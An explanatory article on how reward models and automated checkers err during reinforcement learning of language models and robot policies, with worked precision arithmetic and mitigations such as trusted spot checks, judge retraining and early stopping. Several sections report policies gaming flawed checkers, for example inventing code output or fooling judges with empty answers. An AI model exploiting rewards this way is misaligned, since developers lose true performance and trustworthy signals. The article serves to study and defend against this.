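The constant did slightly better on every task. The comparison is unfair to the method because the constant uses the exact success rate, which nobody knows in advance. The sample is also small, at 50 attempts per task. Still, these Brier scores don't show the clear lead over a constant that the method had in simulation.

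## Does a calibrated score stay calibrated when a policy is trained on it?

A calibrated score usually does not stay calibrated when a policy is trained on it. Its calibration holds for the attempts a developer checked, and using the score changes the mix of attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest score favours attempts that scored too high. Training on the score changes the policy, which then produces attempts unlike those the developer checked.

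### Choosing the highest score

Suppose eight attempts each have a 50% chance of passing. The reward model's scores average 0.5 but contain random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores will be about 0.64 on average, but the attempt that received it still has only a 50% chance of passing.

A reliability diagram would expose this fault, because attempts scored 0.64 would pass too rarely. But selection can also spoil a score that lies exactly on the diagonal. Suppose a policy makes one attempt at each of 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

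| Tasks | Scores 0.9 and passes | Scores 0.9 and fails | Scores 0 and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Hard | 0 | 10 | 90 |

A calibrated score can lose its calibration when it is used to select attempts. Suppose a policy makes one attempt at each of 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On the easy tasks, 90 attempts pass and score 0.9. On the hard tasks, every attempt fails, but 10 still score 0.9. All the other attempts fail and score 0. The score is calibrated, because 90 of the 100 attempts that score 0.9 pass. If the policy instead makes 20 attempts at each task and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, nearly every easy task ends in a pass. But each hard task has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, chance of producing at least one failure that scores 0.9. About 188 of the chosen attempts then score 0.9, and only about 100 of them, or 53%, pass.

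The score was calibrated across all tasks but not within each kind of task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found a milder version of this problem with R2E-Gym's verifier on SWE-bench Verified. The verifier tended to give higher scores on bugs that the agent fixed more often. Its AUC was 0.79 across all bugs but 0.75 among attempts at the same bug. Selection was still useful, since choosing the highest-scoring attempt beat every fixed threshold once the agent had two or more attempts.

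### What share of accepted attempts pass?

Developers often turn a score into a verdict by accepting every attempt above a threshold. Let p be the policy's pass rate, a the fraction of passes accepted and f the fraction of failures accepted. The share of accepted attempts that truly pass, known as *precision*, is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)f].

Here is the result for 1,000 attempts when a reward model accepts 90% of passes and 5% of failures:

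| Pass rate | Passes accepted | Failures accepted | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The reward model is equally accurate in both rows. A developer who tests it on an even mix of passes and failures could therefore think it excellent, even though early in training, when passes are rare, most of its rewards would go to failures.

### Why more tries don't help beyond a point

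If passes are rare, a developer might let the policy keep trying until the checker accepts an attempt. On each try, the chance of an accepted pass is pa, and the chance of any acceptance is s = pa + (1 − p)f. The chance of ending with a true pass within N tries is

pa + (1 − s)pa + … + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹pa = (pa/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the checker accepts something. It approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves pa/s, the same share as before. With a pass rate of 2%, the numbers are:

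| Tries allowed | Chance of an acceptance | Chance of ending with a true pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 13% |
| 50 | 97% | 26% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 27% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this limit on MBPP and a similar collection, HumanEval. A program was accepted if it passed the original tests, and counted as correct if it also passed a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. Even with unlimited tries, several of these models couldn't match GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try.

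Accepted programs also became less reliable as the number of tries grew. Models solved the easy problems within a few tries, so later acceptances came mostly from hard problems, where false successes were more likely. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program 1 and each false success −4. The best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. With a large enough penalty for false successes, the best choice was not to try at all.

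These figures may overstate the number of false successes, because extended tests can be wrong too, as the MBPP comparison showed.

Iyengar's October 2026 study repeated part of this analysis with more models and found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the original tests. On HumanEval, the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong. That share can still be lower for a strong model because it writes far fewer wrong programs. Suppose the weak model's programs are correct 10% of the time and the strong model's 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. Then about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

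### How training changes the attempts

Resampling leaves the policy unchanged, but training makes rewarded attempts more common, including failures that the checker accepts. The fraction of failures it accepts can therefore rise sharply.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, using checkers with deliberate errors. One checker also accepted near-misses, which were wrong answers close to the right one. By about the 50th update, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the model gave. Nearly all attempts then earned the same reward, so the model had little to learn from, and its true accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a correct checker.

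The next checker accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer mistakes at the start, but training ended worse, apparently because its rewards pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low.

Other checkers in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, so accuracy levelled off, ending at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and invented the output, and final accuracy was 0.6%. Training with a correct checker gave 85.6%. The damage depended on how often the untrained model already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to occur with correct answers.

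Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the reward rises while true success falls. Suppose a checker accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. If A is the fraction of attempts it accepts and q is the share of those that are false successes, the true success rate is A(1 − q). Suppose A rises from 0.50 to 0.60 during training while q rises from 10% to 30%. The reward is up by 10 points, but true success has fallen from 45% to 42%. In general, true success falls when

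A × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in A).

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a policy trained on a flawed checker while an exact checker scored the same attempts. After 150 updates, the flawed checker's average score was 0.940, but the true average had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Another kind of flaw did no harm in the same experiments.

Scores can also drift as the policy gets better. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on wrong answers to mathematics problems from a smaller and a larger version of Llama 3.1. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine still accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about as many as expected by chance. The comparison uses two separate models instead of one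 policy during training, but it suggests that a threshold chosen at the start may be too low later.

### Do false successes do more harm than false failures?

In the earlier example with a 2% pass rate, rejecting 10% of passes removes two of the 20 deserved rewards, while accepting 5% of failures adds 49 undeserved ones.

In an early comparison, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained agents in three game worlds with rewards from vision-language models. The rewards were based on how closely an agent's behaviour resembled a written instruction. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs. On average, agents trained with these rewards scored 41% to 49% lower than agents rewarded only for exploring new situations.

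To separate the two errors, Huang and colleagues built two artificial reward models, one that left out some deserved rewards and one that added small undeserved rewards in parts of the map. The undeserved rewards lowered scores more. This is consistent with their theory, in which overestimating progress, but not underestimating it, loosens an upper limit on how far the policy can fall short of the best one. A looser limit doesn't prove that the policy will do worse, though. They also warn that their tasks had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false successes.

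Later work found a smaller difference when errors are random. Such errors leave the best policy unchanged as long as a is greater than f. *Rate or Fate?*, a January 2026 paper on coding tasks, predicts that training collapses if a is less than f, with both kinds of error counting equally. In the paper's experiments with a − f = 0.3, however, Gupta and Joshi report scores of 16.0 when most errors were false failures and 14.6 when most were false successes, compared with 20.8 without errors.

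*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tested a grid of random error rates in code training. These are the best average test scores during training:

| False failures | False successes | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of passes | 5% of failures | 0.892 |
| 50% of passes | 5% of failures | 0.896 |
| 5% of passes | 50% of failures | 0.878 |
| 50% of passes | 50% of failures | 0.781 |

The gap between the two middle rows is small, and each setting used only one random seed. The paper concludes that its results don't show a general preference for avoiding either error.

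The difference is much larger when errors recur on the same kind of attempt. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task, so the false failures only delayed training. But the "python" checker rewarded a behaviour that replaced correct reasoning.

False failures still harm training. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing naturally occurring false failures in a mathematics experiment raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5. If a checker rejects every correct attempt at some type of task, the policy gets no signal for learning that type.

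Their review of 58 studies concludes that the harm from a reward error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and repeat it. This fits the evidence well, including the robot policy that earned rewards for picking up a nut without ever fitting it over the peg. But most of the reviewed studies involve mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

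### Checking a reward model before training in a world model

*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in the reward models used to train its robot policies. The policies were trained inside a world model, a video generator that predicts what the camera would see after each movement. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, gave each generated video a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

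The team tested Qwen3-VL and Robometer on about 10,000 recorded attempts from each of four task sets in LIBERO, a robot simulator. They measured precision and *recall*, the share of true passes that the reward model accepts:

| Task set | Qwen3-VL precision | Qwen3-VL recall | Robometer precision | Robometer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects | 90.6% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| New goals | 61.1% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 8.9% |

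On new goals, nearly four in ten of the attempts Qwen3-VL accepted were failures, and it missed three quarters of the successes. With a world model tuned on 500 attempts from each task set, training raised the policy's success rate by 33.4 percentage points on new objects and 11.2 on new goals. With an untuned world model, the gain was smaller on new objects (0.8 points) than on new goals (8.0 points). The untuned model generated poor videos of unfamiliar objects, so a reward model that was accurate on recorded attempts had little reliable evidence to judge.

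Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL for five verdicts on each video and required at least four to be "success". For Robometer, they required a success probability of at least 0.85. They didn't compare these thresholds with lower ones, so it is unknown whether the strict thresholds helped.

The team tested a second safeguard. Whenever Qwen3-VL judged a video a success, the world model generated another from the same robot movements but with new random noise. If Qwen3-VL judged the new video a failure, the team excluded the attempt from the update. With the untuned world model, this raised the average gain from 6.0 to 8.9 points. The check catches false successes caused by a chance error in one video, but not mistakes that Qwen3-VL makes every time.

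A reward model trained on only ten demonstrations per task set did much worse. A strict threshold can't fix a reward model that doesn't separate passes from failures. At the original threshold of 0.9, this one accepted almost nothing, so the team lowered the threshold to 0.5. Training on its pass-or-fail labels reduced the average success rate by 11.7 points with the untuned world model.

The full method also worked on a real robot arm. Across four tasks with 30 trials each, average success rose from 50.0% to 71.7%.

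### Trusted checks during training

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer can't detect false successes from the training record alone. Suppose every accepted attempt is correct in one case, while some are wrong in another. If the checker gives the same verdicts in both, the logs, rewards and updates will also look the same. The developer therefore needs another source of information about correctness, such as a person measuring the peg or reviewing the patch.

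A small sample can reveal a large change. If 20% of accepted attempts have become false successes, a random sample of 20 accepted attempts has a 99% chance of including at least one. The sample has to come from the current policy, and the developer should also check some rejected attempts for false failures.

Trusted verdicts can be used to correct training as well as monitor it. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. Doing this once every ten updates was enough to overcome most of the plateaus, but preventing collapse required it every second update. Even then, the policy usually kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers. Moya and colleagues used trusted verdicts on some of the accepted attempts to build a correction. In tests that included a language model, this correction reduced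 false successes and increased correct answers.

### Retraining on new failures

When trusted checks find false successes, the developer can add them to the reward model's training data. The best evidence for this is an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, in which policies learned to fool a language-model judge with short pieces of text or empty answers. Retraining the judge on such text cut the average number of false successes during policy training from 655 to 42. It also prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge.

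A fresh search still found text that fooled the retrained judges in 8.75% to 31% of cases, so one round of retraining isn't enough. The exploits were much cruder than a near-miss such as a peg that stops a millimetre short, so the result may not carry over to near-misses. Retraining also changes the scores, so the developer has to check calibration again after each round.

### Stricter thresholds

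Raising the threshold improves precision only if it removes a larger proportion of accepted failures than of accepted passes. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the share of passes accepted from 90% to 60%, and the share of failures accepted from 5% to 0.5%. At a pass rate of 2%, precision rises from 27% to 71%, but a third of the passes that were accepted before lose their reward.

Huang and colleagues tested a cautious reward, given once when the similarity score passed a high threshold, instead of repeated rewards of varying size. With one reward model, this raised the score in a grid-based navigation game from 12.4 to 31.2, but it made no clear difference in Montezuma's Revenge. Both the threshold and the number of rewards changed, so the threshold may not explain all of the improvement.

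The best threshold also depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar found that when an agent had only one attempt at each bug, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and there were no others to replace them. With four or more attempts, a stricter threshold was worthwhile.

### Combining several judges

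If three reward models each accept 90% of passes and 5% of failures, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 73% of passes but only about 0.01% of failures. At a pass rate of 2%, requiring all three to accept would raise precision to 99%.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. In data that Iyengar analysed, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and voting increased the share of correct final answers by up to 4.8 percentage points.

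Gupta and Joshi found no tests of combined judges as training rewards in the studies they reviewed. Even judges that disagree at first could end up making the same errors as the policy learns to satisfy all of them.

### Stopping when the score and true success diverge

A developer can save the policy at regular intervals, measure its true success each time, and stop training when success falls while the reward keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where this could have helped. Policies were trained to answer medical questions using rewards from either a weak or a strong language-model judge. With the weak judge, the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at 0.293 after 200 updates. By update 450, the policy had lost a quarter of its gain on that benchmark, although the training reward had continued to rise.

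Stopping at update 200 would have kept the best version of the policy trained with the weak judge, but the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving and reached 0.316. Stopping early therefore limits the damage from a weak judge but doesn't replace a strong one.

If a developer measures ten saved versions on the same small sample and picks the one with the highest score, that score will probably be too high, because picking the highest favors versions whose scores were raised by noise. The developer still needs to check the chosen version on new attempts.
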